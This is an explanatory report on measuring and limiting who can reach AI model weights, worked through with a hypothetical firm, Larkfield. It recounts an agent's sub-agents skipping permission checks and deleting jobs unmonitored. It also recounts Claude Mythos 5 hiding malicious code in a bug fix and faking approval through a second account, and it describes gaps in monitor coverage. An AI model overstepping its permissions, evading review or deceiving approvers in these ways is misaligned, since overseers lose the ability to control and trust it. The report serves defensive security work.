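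Agents also complicate the figure of 15 engineers. Clinton reports that by July 2026, an internal agent was writing more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic. If two agents could submit changes to Larkfield's inference program, the company should report 15 people and two agents, and say whether a person has to approve the agents' changes.

### Sub-agents and the deleted jobs

An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to work on parts of a task. If Asha's agent starts eight sub-agents, there are nine running instances but still only one account and one person. The number of instances matters less than what they are allowed to do and whether anyone is monitoring them.

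According to ai.rud.is's account of section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster, a group of linked machines, that held "very sensitive resources". Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring didn't cover it either. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which alerted staff. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

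Neither ai.rud.is nor thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says whether the sensitive resources included model weights, and neither reports that an agent read or copied any. An agent allowed to delete jobs may not be allowed to open weights. The incident is evidence that agents can work unsupervised on a sensitive cluster, but not that they exposed the weights.

An access list would not have helped, because it would have shown one employee with permission to use the cluster before, during and after the deletion. The number of agents running unmonitored on sensitive machines would have been a more useful warning sign. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very probably have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks. But thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive clusters.

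"Monitored" also needs a definition. One of Anthropic's monitors examined a quarter of the high-impact actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools, according to ai.rud.is. Flagged actions can also go unreviewed. Anthropic's April update mentions two occasions on which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs. Monitors flagged both, but a later filtering stage didn't pass them on to researchers, so they seem to be separate from the August case. Anthropic also acknowledges in the update that it occasionally gave the model "relatively sensitive internal access".

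Anthropic plans to monitor AI agents and employees in the same way. Under its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company aims to have central records of all critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)".

### Agents that approve requests

Companies have begun to let models approve actions, partly because people do it badly. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its requests for permission, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Anthropic built an automatic mode in which a model decides whether a command may run. The model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted.

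Those figures are for commands in a coding tool, but a 17% miss rate is still a good reason to keep Anthropic's rule that a second employee approves access to weights. A model that took over that job would count as an approver, listed separately from the human ones. If two of Larkfield's six approvers let agents answer for them, the company would still list six approvers, but only four people would be making decisions.

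Two-party control also depends on the two parties being independent. If the agent making a request and the agent approving it run on the same model, one misleading document could fool both. A single agent might even act as both parties. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards. The model submitted a change to an open-source project that hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval, according to ai.rud.is. A system that checks only for two different accounts would accept such an approval. Larkfield's system should trace every account, including each agent's, to the person responsible for it, and refuse the request if the requesting and approving accounts lead to the same person.

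## How should machines, copies and backups be counted?

People, programs and AI agents all reach the weights through machines, and someone who controls a machine may not need permission to open the files on it. Larkfield encrypts the weights in its central store, so someone who stole one of the disks would get only scrambled data. But the machines that run the model have to decrypt the weights to use them.

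A machine needs the unencrypted weights to compute an answer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic, explains that methods for computing on encrypted numbers were not mature enough for the scale and speed of inference. Each machine therefore decrypts the weights when the service starts. The weights then stay in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026). On an ordinary machine, anyone with physical access or enough control of the system software can read them (Asad and Grunseid, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

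Larkfield's 5,000 inference machines are therefore 5,000 places to find decrypted weights, although one machine may not hold a whole model. Yuan and colleagues simulated Kimi K3 running on 32 chips, or four machines of eight chips each. If Larkfield's model is the same size, its machines hold 1,250 complete copies. A thief would have to read four machines to get a complete copy, which is only a small obstacle for an administrator who controls all four.

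### Layers of control

Several kinds of administrator can control the same machine. On a rented one, most of them work for the cloud company.

| Layer | What someone in control of it can do | Who usually controls it on a rented machine |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Read the memory of programs on the machine | The developer |
| Virtual-machine manager | Read or copy the memory of the virtual machines it runs | The cloud company |
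| Firmware | Change how the machine starts and which protections it turns on | The cloud company and the manufacturers |
| Remote management | Restart the machine from elsewhere, with different software | The cloud company |
| Physical custody | Remove disks, attach devices, replace parts | The cloud company and its contractors |

A hypervisor, or virtual-machine manager, is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Firmware is built-in software that runs before the operating system. Remote management usually relies on a small separate computer inside the server, which works even when the main computer is off.

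Permissions in the weights store don't restrict people who control these layers. If Larkfield removed Asha's permission to read the weights, she could no longer open the files, but a cloud engineer who can copy a virtual machine's memory would be unaffected. Some layers offer a more direct route. Someone who uses remote management to restart a machine, for example, would clear its memory and have to wait for the weights to load again.

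Other customers of the same cloud can also be a danger. Jain and colleagues describe attackers who share a network, or the fast links between chips, with the developer's machine but control nothing on it. These attackers get only unlabelled raw data, but they can reconstruct the model from it because popular AI software stores weights in large, orderly blocks. CloakLM scatters the blocks to make this harder, but it offers no defence against someone who controls the operating system, the virtual-machine manager or the firmware. At its third security level, RAND would instead allow no less-secure uses and no other organisation's work on a machine that holds weights or their encryption keys.

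For each group of machines, Larkfield should record who controls each layer, how many people have that control, and whether other customers share the hardware. It needs this information whether or not its security policy calls cloud staff "insiders".

### Where the machines are

Training machines are easier to keep track of than inference machines, even when there are thousands of them. Jain and colleagues note that developers confine training, which constantly changes the weights, to a small number of tightly managed clusters. Inference uses finished weights, which stay the same through millions of requests, and developers spread copies of them across rented machines in many places. Larkfield has 1,000 training machines at one site that it runs itself. It has 3,000 inference machines with one cloud company, 1,500 with another and 500 in its own data centre.

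Inference machines also need more contact with the outside world. A training cluster exchanges data with it too, but the developer can decide when and how, while an inference machine has to handle requests from the public at all hours. RAND's fifth level would therefore put training on a completely isolated network, which could release no more than 50 gigabytes a month. Transferring Kimi K3's weights out at that rate would take about 31 months. For public services, RAND proposed tamper-proof devices that would hold the weights and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning, but in 2024 it knew of no such device.

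Some machines do both jobs, such as those that ran copies of the model during training in Yao and He's experiment. Larkfield should count machines like these as hosts even if it thinks of them as temporary helpers.

Each additional cloud company brings its own administrators, firmware and technicians, and a thief needs to compromise only the weakest of them. Anthropic requires outside companies that host its models to have security equivalent to its own, including code review by several people, protection against insiders, and approval and logging of access. These rules govern how a provider's staff work but don't limit the number of staff. RAND's fourth security level requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet that level's storage rules.

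A developer that builds its own data centres takes over the lower layers and the people who maintain them. Its own staff count may rise even as the total number of people who control its machines falls. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security because it was building data centres and using more "bare-metal" machines, which run without a cloud company's virtual-machine manager. It also planned to run inference in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It had used its prototypes mostly to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, and they lacked physical security to match.

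### What confidential computing changes

Confidential computing is a way to run a program on a machine without letting the machine's administrators see what it is processing. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected program or virtual machine, called an enclave, with a key that the operating system and the virtual-machine manager never hold. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic combine the two to deliver weights safely to a rented machine:

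1. The developer encrypts the weights, stores them with the cloud company and puts the decryption key in a separate key service.
2. The cloud machine starts the enclave, and the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the enclave's software.
3. The enclave sends the key service an attestation that contains the fingerprint and a temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
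5. If both are in order, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering users.

If the hardware works as designed, the cloud company's administrators can shut the enclave down but can't read what is in it, so Larkfield can take them out of the count.

Larkfield's own engineers remain in the count because the 15 who control the inference program could write a version that sends the weights elsewhere. The attestation would accurately identify that version, but the engineers would get the weights if they could also add its fingerprint to the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the cloud company each build the program from the same source code and compare the results, so that neither can secretly add anything. When Larkfield replaces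 a flawed program, it should also remove the old version's fingerprint from the list. Otherwise, an attacker could run that version, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. The inventory should therefore include the number of approved versions.

For large models the protection has to extend to the AI chips, where the weights are held most of the time. NVIDIA's recent chips support this, but researchers disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are. Jain and colleagues say the chip controls who may read its memory but stores the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Jain and colleagues are more convincing because they explain the engineering reason, while Asad and Grunseid tested only speed and assumed the security. If Jain and colleagues are right, someone who can probe the chip itself might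 still recover the weights. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because most of NVIDIA's system is closed, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports.

Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without confidential computing because it adds a delay of roughly 10–20%. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, compared speeds with and without this protection on a single machine with eight NVIDIA chips. Inference lost 1–3% of its speed when well configured, but 30–40% with standard software. Training lost 10–13%. The company's name suggests a commercial interest in low figures, but comparing results on the same machine is a sound method. The test didn't cover traffic between machines, so it doesn't show how much a model spread across four machines would slow down.

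Published designs for confidential computing also don't show how widely it is used. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* described the technology as something the company was "researching and building". The summary of a June talk by Clinton (2026) calls it "the control that protects the control", meaning that it protects the weights of models that will protect other software. Neither source gives the number of Anthropic's machines that use it. Unless a developer says which of its machines have this protection, an auditor should assume that the machines' administrators can read the weights.

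### Weaknesses in the hardware

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, but RAND attached three conditions. The enclave must resist physical attacks, which the versions for AI chips did not do at the time. It must run only audited, signed code that can't output the weights, and the key must originate inside the enclave and never leave it.

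Researchers have since found ways around the protections on ordinary processors. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's system in which a malicious virtual-machine manager can read and alter the protected memory, or forge an attestation. For an affected machine, Larkfield would have to add back the cloud administrators it had removed from its count.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) undermined both Intel's and AMD's protections with a small device whose parts cost $159. Someone needs brief physical access to the machine once to install it. The researchers suggest that a technician or contractor could do this, or that someone could tamper with the hardware before delivery. The attack also requires control of the machine's system software, so it takes at least two people if a cloud company gives that control and physical access to different people.

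SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a further problem with attestation, studied by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A protocol for connecting to protected machines checks which software is running but not which server is running it, so an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects the system Meta built to process WhatsApp messages privately. A developer that releases decryption keys after a similar check should find out whether its own system has the same weakness.

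Since new hardware flaws keep appearing, Larkfield should report separately how many people could read the weights on its protected machines if the hardware works and how many could if it fails. When researchers publish a new attack, the company can then see at once how many people could use it to read the weights.

### Finding every copy

A company can protect its running machines well and still lose the weights from a forgotten disk. RAND warns that weights remain easy to steal if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, however good the rest of the security is. An inventory should include at least these kinds of copy:

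| Copy | What a thief would get | Why an inventory might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The model at one stage of training | The training program makes it automatically |
| Compressed version | A smaller model that may work almost as well | The file has a different size and format |
| Fine-tuned version | An adapted model, or only the changes | Another team may store it under a new name |
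| Cache | The model, or one machine's share of it | The inference program saves it to restart faster |
| Snapshot | Whatever a disk or virtual machine held at that moment | The storage system makes it on a schedule |
| Disaster-recovery copy | The whole model | It sits at a second site |
| Retired disk | Anything that nobody erased | It no longer appears on the network |

Some of these copies are more dangerous than others. Certain fine-tuning methods save only a small file of changes, which is useless without the original weights. A snapshot of a virtual machine may include its memory, and therefore decrypted weights, even if every file on its disk is encrypted.

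At RAND's second security level, a company may store weights only on servers, not on laptops or as ordinary files that people can put anywhere. RAND accepts that researchers may still make untracked copies, so the company must either block copies that break the rules or search its network for them regularly. At the third level, the company keeps weights in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and serving users, and staff can't simply create another.

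A program can find an exact copy of the weights by its fingerprint, but compressing the weights or changing their format changes the fingerprint. Larkfield should therefore also search for very large files and for the formats that AI software uses. It can test the search by hiding a harmless file of the right size and checking whether the search finds it. Without this test, a report of "no untracked copies" could mean that the search doesn't work.

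RAND also suggests putting fake weights on a poorly protected server and raising an alarm if anyone opens them, though many experts think such traps don't work. A company that uses them needs to leave the fakes out of its count without revealing to most employees which copies are fake.

### What deletion proves

Suppose Larkfield deletes a compressed version of its model on 1 March. The log shows only that someone deleted the file from one store. If the company keeps its nightly backups for 90 days, anyone who can restore them can recover the file until late May. Larkfield should keep the file in its inventory until the last backup containing it expires, and check whether the disaster-recovery site follows the same schedule.

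Disks need their own records. Anthropic's security measures include restricted storage locations and procedures for securely destroying storage media. For Larkfield, a useful record would list each disk's serial number, when it left its machine and who witnessed its destruction. If 60 disks have left the racks and Larkfield has destruction records for 57, it should count the other three as possible copies.

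Encryption offers a quicker way to get rid of many copies. If all of them depend on one key, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups and on lost disks. This works only if nobody kept a copy of the key or of the decrypted weights. Key services often have backups, so RAND's fifth level forbids any means of recovering a lost key. That makes destruction final, but the company could also lose its model if the key were destroyed by accident.

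Encrypted copies still belong in the inventory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could store them and wait for someone to steal the key or break the encryption.

### Who holds the keys

Keeping decryption keys away from the disks reduces the number of people who can act alone. Five people administer Larkfield's central store, and the three account administrators on its access list also control the key service. If no one belongs to both groups, copying and decrypting the files would take one person from each, and there are 15 such pairs. If a storage administrator also joined the key group, that person could copy and decrypt the files alone.

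The location of the key service also affects who can use the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options. A cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but the cloud company could technically use the keys. So could anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account, because that account can change the rules about who may decrypt. Running the service on the developer's own machine removes the cloud company's access to the keys, but the developer then has to secure the service and check attestations correctly. If the service runs inside the enclave, the key never leaves protected memory. This option is the hardest to build, and RAND's two highest levels effectively require it.

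For any of these designs, the count of key holders should include everyone who can change the rules for releasing the key, just as the count of people includes account administrators. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

### One model's inventory

Larkfield can now list where its model is and who controls each place. The last column leaves out the 15 engineers who control the inference program, because the company has already counted them.

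| Location | Hosts | People who can release the key | People who administer the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training site | 1,000 | 3 | 18 |
| Central store | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| Cloud A, with confidential computing | 3,000 | 3 | 70 |
| Cloud B, ordinary machines | 1,500 | 3, plus cloud staff (number unknown) | Unknown |
| Own inference site | 500 | 3 | 27 |
| Disaster-recovery site | 20 | 3 | The same 5 as the central store |
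| **Total, counting each person once** | **6,040** | **3, plus unknown** | **120, plus unknown** |

The 120 administrators don't all have the same access. The five at the central store handle only encrypted files, and confidential computing should prevent the 70 at Cloud A from reading the weights. That leaves 45 people who administer machines where the weights are unprotected in memory. If an attack like *Mior* worked at Cloud A, that number would rise to 115. As with the 15 engineers, some of these people may already be on the list of 40.

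The key column shows that the same three people can release the key at all six locations, so a thief who took over one of their accounts could unlock every encrypted copy they had also stolen. Larkfield could reduce this risk by requiring two of the three to approve any change to the key service's rules.

Cloud B is the largest gap in the inventory. It has 1,500 machines without confidential computing, and its own staff can use the key service. Until Cloud B discloses how many of its staff have access, Larkfield should report its figure as "at least 45".

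## How does temporary access compare with permanent access?

Larkfield's inventory lists who can access the weights but not when. All 12 of its weight readers have standing access, so they can open the files at any time. The alternative is just-in-time access, which someone requests when they need it and which expires after a limited time. A person who has no access now but may request it is an eligible holder.

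In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommended that AI developers use just-in-time access. Nobody would have persistent access to the most critical systems, and anyone who needed access would request it temporarily from a coworker and give a business reason. Anthropic said that major technology companies already used this design widely and that even small AI labs could adopt it. But the design is hard to implement fully, and Anthropic was still reducing its own persistent access in 2026.

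### How a temporary grant works

Suppose Ben is an eligible holder at Larkfield and wants to find out why a training run produced a faulty checkpoint. His request could go like this:

1. Ben names the folder he needs, what he wants to do with it and for how long.
2. He gives a reason and links to the record of the faulty run, so that someone else can check it.
3. He proves his identity with a physical security key, on a laptop that the company manages.
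4. A second person compares the request with the reason, then approves or refuses it.
5. The system adds Ben to the group that can read the folder and starts a four-hour timer.
6. When the timer runs out, the system removes him from the group and closes any session he still has open.
7. The log keeps the request, the reason, the approver's name, the start and end times, and a list of the files Ben opened.

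Anthropic's two-party control, as the company described it in May 2025, follows much the same order. The second person must authorise the request "at the time of the request", which seems to rule out a manager approving a month of visits in advance. Anthropic's security keys work only with particular web addresses, so a fake login page can't easily capture a usable credential. Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights.

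Temporary access also makes suspicious activity easier to spot. If nobody has a current grant, any person's attempt to open the weights deserves investigation. Larkfield's security staff could read every request if there were a few hundred a month. By contrast, the model that monitored Anthropic employees' use of the company's coding agent raised about 10,000 alerts a week in early 2026. Anthropic used other models to filter and summarise these alerts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

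In February 2026, Anthropic described hourly re-authentication for its privileged cloud identities. This differs from a temporary grant because someone with a permanent permission keeps it each time they prove their identity again.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly Anthropic applies two-party control. The company redacted part of its description in February, citing public safety, and again in April, citing intellectual property. According to ai.rud.is, in August it listed ten security controls, including second approval and hourly re-authentication, but redacted caveats on six of them without saying which.

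OpenAI has a comparable system called AccessManager. According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, an employee searches for a resource, and a model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests roles that would give access to it. This is meant to steer people away from roles that allow more than they need. Humans check the model's suggestion, and more than one person must approve the access if the rules for that role require it. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that access through AccessManager is time-limited and that access to unreleased weights needs approval from several people.

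OpenAI's undated job advert *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform* describes a later stage of this work. The new manager would "replace broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access" and give AI agents their own time-limited permissions. Some broad standing access therefore probably remained when OpenAI wrote the advert, but the advert doesn't show whether any of it reached model weights.

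### Four ways to measure it

A single headcount can't describe a system in which people gain and lose access several times a month. Larkfield needs four numbers for each period:

- Standing holders are the people whose access stays in force until someone removes it.
- Eligible holders are the people who can request access.
- Peak access is the largest number of people with access at the same moment.
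- Person-hours of access are the durations of all grants added together. A standing holder contributes every hour in the period.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example counts all 40 people on Larkfield's list as standing holders, whatever their grade. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so they have 40 × 720 = 28,800 person-hours of access. If Larkfield had a just-in-time scheme with 120 eligible holders, and each took three four-hour grants a month, the total would be 120 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 person-hours.

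| Measure for one month | Current list | Proposed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Standing holders | 40 | 0 |
| Eligible holders | 0 | 120 |
| Peak access | 40 | 19 |
| Person-hours | 28,800 | 1,440 |

Person-hours of access would fall by 95%, but the number of people who can obtain access would triple. Larkfield could truthfully publish either figure, and a reader who saw only one would be badly misled.

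Dividing the month's 1,440 person-hours of access by its 720 hours gives an average of two people with access at any moment. But people don't spread their work evenly over nights and weekends. If they used all their access during eight-hour days on 22 working days, the average during those hours would be about eight. The assumed peak of 19 might occur when a training run fails and many engineers investigate at once.

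The zero in the table is idealized, because Larkfield's six approvers could still approve requests at any time and its three account administrators could still add people to the eligible group. The company should keep reporting both groups separately. The zero also covers only people, since service accounts that have to work unattended would keep standing access.

### Which threats each number tracks

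Suppose a thief hijacks a session that an employee has already logged in to. At a random moment, 40 people's sessions would be useful to the thief under the current arrangement, compared with an average of two under the proposed one. Person-hours are therefore a good measure of this threat. Peak access measures the worst case. Under the proposed arrangement, a software flaw that exposed every open session at once could give the thief 19 people's access at the busiest time.

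A thief who can stay on an eligible holder's laptop can wait for the next grant. If the holder takes three evenly spaced grants a month, that wait is at most ten days. Short grants therefore protect much better against a quick break-in than against an intruder who goes unnoticed for weeks.

A disloyal employee can also be patient, choose when to ask, and usually find a legitimate work reason to open the weights. A four-hour grant is more than long enough to copy Kimi K3 over a fast connection. Even at 100 megabits per second, an employee could take 180 gigabytes in one grant, 540 in a month, and the whole model in under three months. Person-hours are a poor measure of this threat. The number of eligible holders, the quality of the second approval, and the limit on outgoing data matter more.

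Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders reflects this by including eligible holders. By that definition, Larkfield's scheme would increase the group from 40 people to 120, so a security promise that excluded sophisticated insiders would exclude three times as many people, even though total access had fallen by 95%.

Temporary access reduces some risks from careless employees but could increase others. If an employee leaves a credential in a shared document, the danger lasts as long as the permission behind it, so fewer person-hours of permission help. But many accidents, such as saving weights to the wrong disk, happen only while someone is working with the files. Each of the 40 people with standing access has permission for 720 hours a month, but if each works with the weights for only 12 of them, that is 480 hours of use in total. The proposed scheme would allow up to 1,440 hours,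 so the opportunities for this kind of accident could triple. Larkfield should record hours of use as well as hours of permission.

### How temporary access becomes permanent

A just-in-time system can drift back towards standing access even if its rules don't change. Each way this happens leaves evidence that Larkfield can count.

| What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Approvers accept requests automatically | Approval rate, median time to approve, share of planted bad requests refused |
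| People renew grants repeatedly | Longest unbroken access by one person |
| Time limits are too long | Median grant length, longest grant, share of grants at the maximum |
| Emergency accounts stay active | Number of accounts, number of uses, share of uses reviewed within a day |
| Sessions outlive their grants | Sessions still open after expiry |
| Copies outlive their grants | Copies made during a grant that still exist afterwards |

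If Ben renews a four-hour grant six times a day, he in effect has permanent access, but the median grant length is still four hours. Larkfield should therefore join grants to the same person that follow each other closely, say within an hour, and report the longest run. If those grants overlap, it should count the shared hours only once.

Long limits have the same effect with less effort, since a 30-day grant is standing access for that month. If people made the same 360 requests a month and always asked for the maximum, a 24-hour limit would raise person-hours from 1,440 to 8,640. People have a reason to ask for the maximum, because it saves them from asking twice. Larkfield can check how long after the start of each grant the person last opened a file. If most people finish within an hour, a four-hour limit is too long.

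Emergency accounts, often called "break-glass" accounts, let someone skip the normal approval when the approval system has failed or no approver is available. A company needs this option, but the account is a form of standing access if its credential works all the time. Two such accounts, each with one holder, would add 2 × 720 = 1,440 person-hours, as many as all the ordinary grants combined. Larkfield's true reduction would then be 90%. Larkfield could seal each credential so that two people have to open it together, raise an alarm on every use and replace the credential afterwards. The number of uses shows whether emergencies are rare. OpenAI's advert also sets the goal that "break-glass is exceptional". Anthropic said in May 2025 that it planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and to track whether it resolved exceptions on time, but it did not say how many there were.

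Sessions can also outlast the permission that started them. Some systems check permission only when they issue a token. If Ben gets a one-hour token a minute before his grant expires, he may be able to read the weights for 59 minutes after it expires. If every grant overran by an hour, 360 grants would add 360 person-hours, or 25%. Hourly re-authentication limits the overrun if the system also checks that the grant is still in force. A program that Ben starts during his grant may run for much longer under a service account.

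When temporary access expires, any copies made during it remain. If Ben saves a compressed version of the model to a research disk at two o'clock, it will still be there when his grant ends at four, and the people who can read that disk may never have requested access to the model. Larkfield should check each grant's log for new copies, then delete them or add them to its inventory.

### Whether approvers read the requests

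The second approval adds little if the approver accepts every request without reading it. A high approval rate doesn't prove that this is happening, because nearly all requests may be legitimate. At 360 requests a month, Larkfield would receive 4,320 a year. If one were malicious, approvers who accepted everything would make the right decision 99.98% of the time.

People also become careless when threats are rare. Anthropic's employees can see and refuse many of the commands that its coding agent proposes. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because reviews almost never turned up anything malicious, so people had little reason to be cautious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. These findings are consistent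 with the 93% approval rate among users of the same tool.

People who approve access to weights may review requests more carefully than users of coding agents do. Six approvers sharing 360 requests would each handle fewer than three per working day, while a coding agent can ask its user for permission many times in an hour. Approvers also know that the weights are valuable. But someone who has approved 500 genuine requests will still expect the next one to be genuine. Anthropic's descriptions of two-party control don't include an approval rate, so they don't show how its approvers behave.

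The median time to approve a request gives some indication of how carefully approvers review requests. If it is nine seconds, few approvers can be opening the record that a requester linked to. A long median is weaker evidence, because requests may have waited unread. Larkfield should therefore measure the time from request to decision to detect delay, and the time from when the approver opens the request to the decision to detect careless approval. The company can also count how often an approver asks a question, shortens a grant or offers narrower access, since each suggests that someone read the request.

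Planted requests provide the best evidence of whether approvers check what they approve. Larkfield's security team could occasionally submit a request with a flaw that a careful reader would notice, such as a link to a training run unrelated to the folder. The system would block access even if the approver accepted the request. If approvers refused 15 out of 20 planted requests, the measured detection rate would be 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Larkfield should pool several months of results before it concludes that approvers have improved.

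Who may approve requests also matters. Anthropic's 2023 proposal refers to "a coworker" and its February 2026 report to "a second employee", but neither phrase makes clear whether the approver needs a particular role. If any eligible holder at Larkfield could approve any other, a disloyal employee would have 119 people to choose from and could pick the most trusting. One useful check is to measure the share of each person's requests that the same colleague approves. A high share should be investigated, although it may have an innocent explanation, such as a small team or a night shift.

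### What delay costs

The main objection to temporary access is that it slows research. If people at Larkfield waited 15 minutes for each of their 360 requests, they would spend 90 hours a month waiting, or 45 minutes each. If each decision took an approver five minutes, approvals would take another 30 hours, or five hours per approver. That is a modest amount of time to spend protecting a frontier model, and people can often do other work while they wait.

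The average wait could be much longer than the median. Suppose one request in 20 arrived at night and waited 12 hours. The total wait would rise from 90 hours to about 300, although the median would still be 15 minutes. If one of those requests came from an engineer trying to restart a failed training run, all 1,000 of Larkfield's training machines could stand idle for 12 hours, and the company would lose 12,000 machine-hours. Larkfield should therefore report its slowest approvals as well as the median, and note what work stopped because of them.

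Delay can also make the weights less secure. Researchers who expect a long wait will ask for the longest grant, renew it before it expires or keep a copy to avoid asking again. Approvers who know a colleague is waiting will feel pressure to say yes quickly. A slow system can cause several of the failures that Larkfield is trying to measure.

Defenders of temporary access reply that a company can remove much of the delay without restoring permanent permissions. It can keep an approver on call at all hours and let researchers do routine work through narrow interfaces that never expose the weights. OpenAI's advert describes a similar approach, with fast access for routine work and tighter controls for sensitive systems. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes and said in 2025 that its stricter review added protection "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". This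 is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns code changes rather than requests for weights, and Anthropic gave no measurements.

Weak security can cause far longer delays. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at tasks) for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The delays followed both a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and tests suggesting that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI was strengthening the containment of its models, so the case doesn't measure delays from approving access to weights. A 15-minute wait for approval still seems minor by comparison, but a 12-hour wait that leaves a training cluster idle is harder to defend. Larkfield should pay for a night-time approver before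 it gives anyone permanent access to avoid such a wait.

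## Why does the number of people with access grow?

Larkfield's list of people with access to the weights grew to 40 one request at a time, without anyone deciding that it should be that long. Most of the requests were reasonable at the time, but people often keep permissions after the work that justified them has ended. Security specialists call this build-up entitlement creep, and it can happen even if every original grant was correct.

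### How people keep access they no longer need

Suppose Elena moves from Larkfield's training team to its product team and gets her new permissions on the first day. Her old colleagues need her help for a few weeks, so she keeps her old permissions too, and nobody sets a date to remove them. Kern, Baumer and colleagues interviewed two consultants and access specialists at five companies for *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies*, and heard of the same pattern. At one company, people who changed departments often kept doing some of their old tasks, so the company knowingly left outdated permissions in place until the transition was over.

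The end of a project is easier to miss than a job change. Larkfield might give five researchers access for a two-month study. When they finish, they move on to other work, but the personnel records don't show the change, so nobody is prompted to revoke their access.

Managers also copy permissions, because the quickest way to set up a new engineer is to request "the same access as Asha". If Asha still has permissions from two earlier projects, the new engineer gets them too, even though that work ended before they arrived. Nested groups can add people even faster. If an administrator puts the evaluation team's group inside the group that can read the weights, everyone who later joins that team can read the weights without requesting access.

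Exceptions last when nobody sets an end date. If the limited-output server breaks before a deadline, a security manager may let two researchers read the files directly until engineers repair it. Months after the repair, the researchers may still have direct access.

Finally, a company can fail to remove someone's access when they leave. It may close an employee's main account but overlook a second one, or not hear that a contractor has left. This is more likely when someone has collected permissions over several jobs at the company because, as Security Magazine points out, they may leave with more access than the IT department knows about.

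Access can even grow without anyone at the company deciding to expand it. In December 2021, Amazon Web Services accidentally changed a ready-made policy to let its support service read stored files, when the service should have been able to see only information about them. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) uses this case to argue that companies should keep checking what ready-made policies allow.

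### Why removal is slower than granting

People who need access will keep asking until they get it, but usually nobody asks for access to be removed. An employee whose work no longer requires access loses nothing by keeping it, and the security team may not know that her work has changed.

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* that people quickly notice a wrongful removal, for which the person who made it is solely responsible, while a wrongful approval is hard to see and everyone who approved the same permission earlier shares the responsibility. At all the companies that Kern and colleagues studied, uninterrupted business was the top priority, and access teams often tolerated surplus permissions rather than stop someone from working.

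Removing access also requires more knowledge than granting it. A colleague only has to check one reason to approve Ben's request, but whoever removes Elena's permission has to know what it does, whether her new job requires it and whether anything else depends on it. Kern and colleagues found that this knowledge was scattered. Central access teams often couldn't tell what a permission did inside a particular system, and some permissions had numbers for names or no description.

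Fast hiring increases the number of access grants, and the staff who should be removing old permissions spend their time on new requests. New managers may not know why the people they supervise have access. Meta (2025) reported that managing and obtaining access took more and more time as its data warehouse grew and access patterns became more complex.

A reorganisation puts many people in Elena's position at once, and may also move the managers who knew which permissions each person needed. But it can also prompt a clean-up. Kern and colleagues' interviewees named organisational change more often than any other reason for correcting permissions outside the regular reviews. These corrections mostly concerned permissions tied to a department. A clean-up of that kind could easily miss permissions granted directly to individuals, which all five companies also had.

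### The arithmetic of growth

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, shows how grants and removals determine the length of the list. In a steady state, when the number of holders is roughly constant:

holders = grants per month × average months people keep each grant

Suppose each grant adds one person. If Larkfield makes four grants a month and people keep each for ten months, it will have 40 holders. If the work behind each grant takes only three months, 12 holders would be enough and the other 28 are surplus. (These 12 are not the 12 people with the reader role.)

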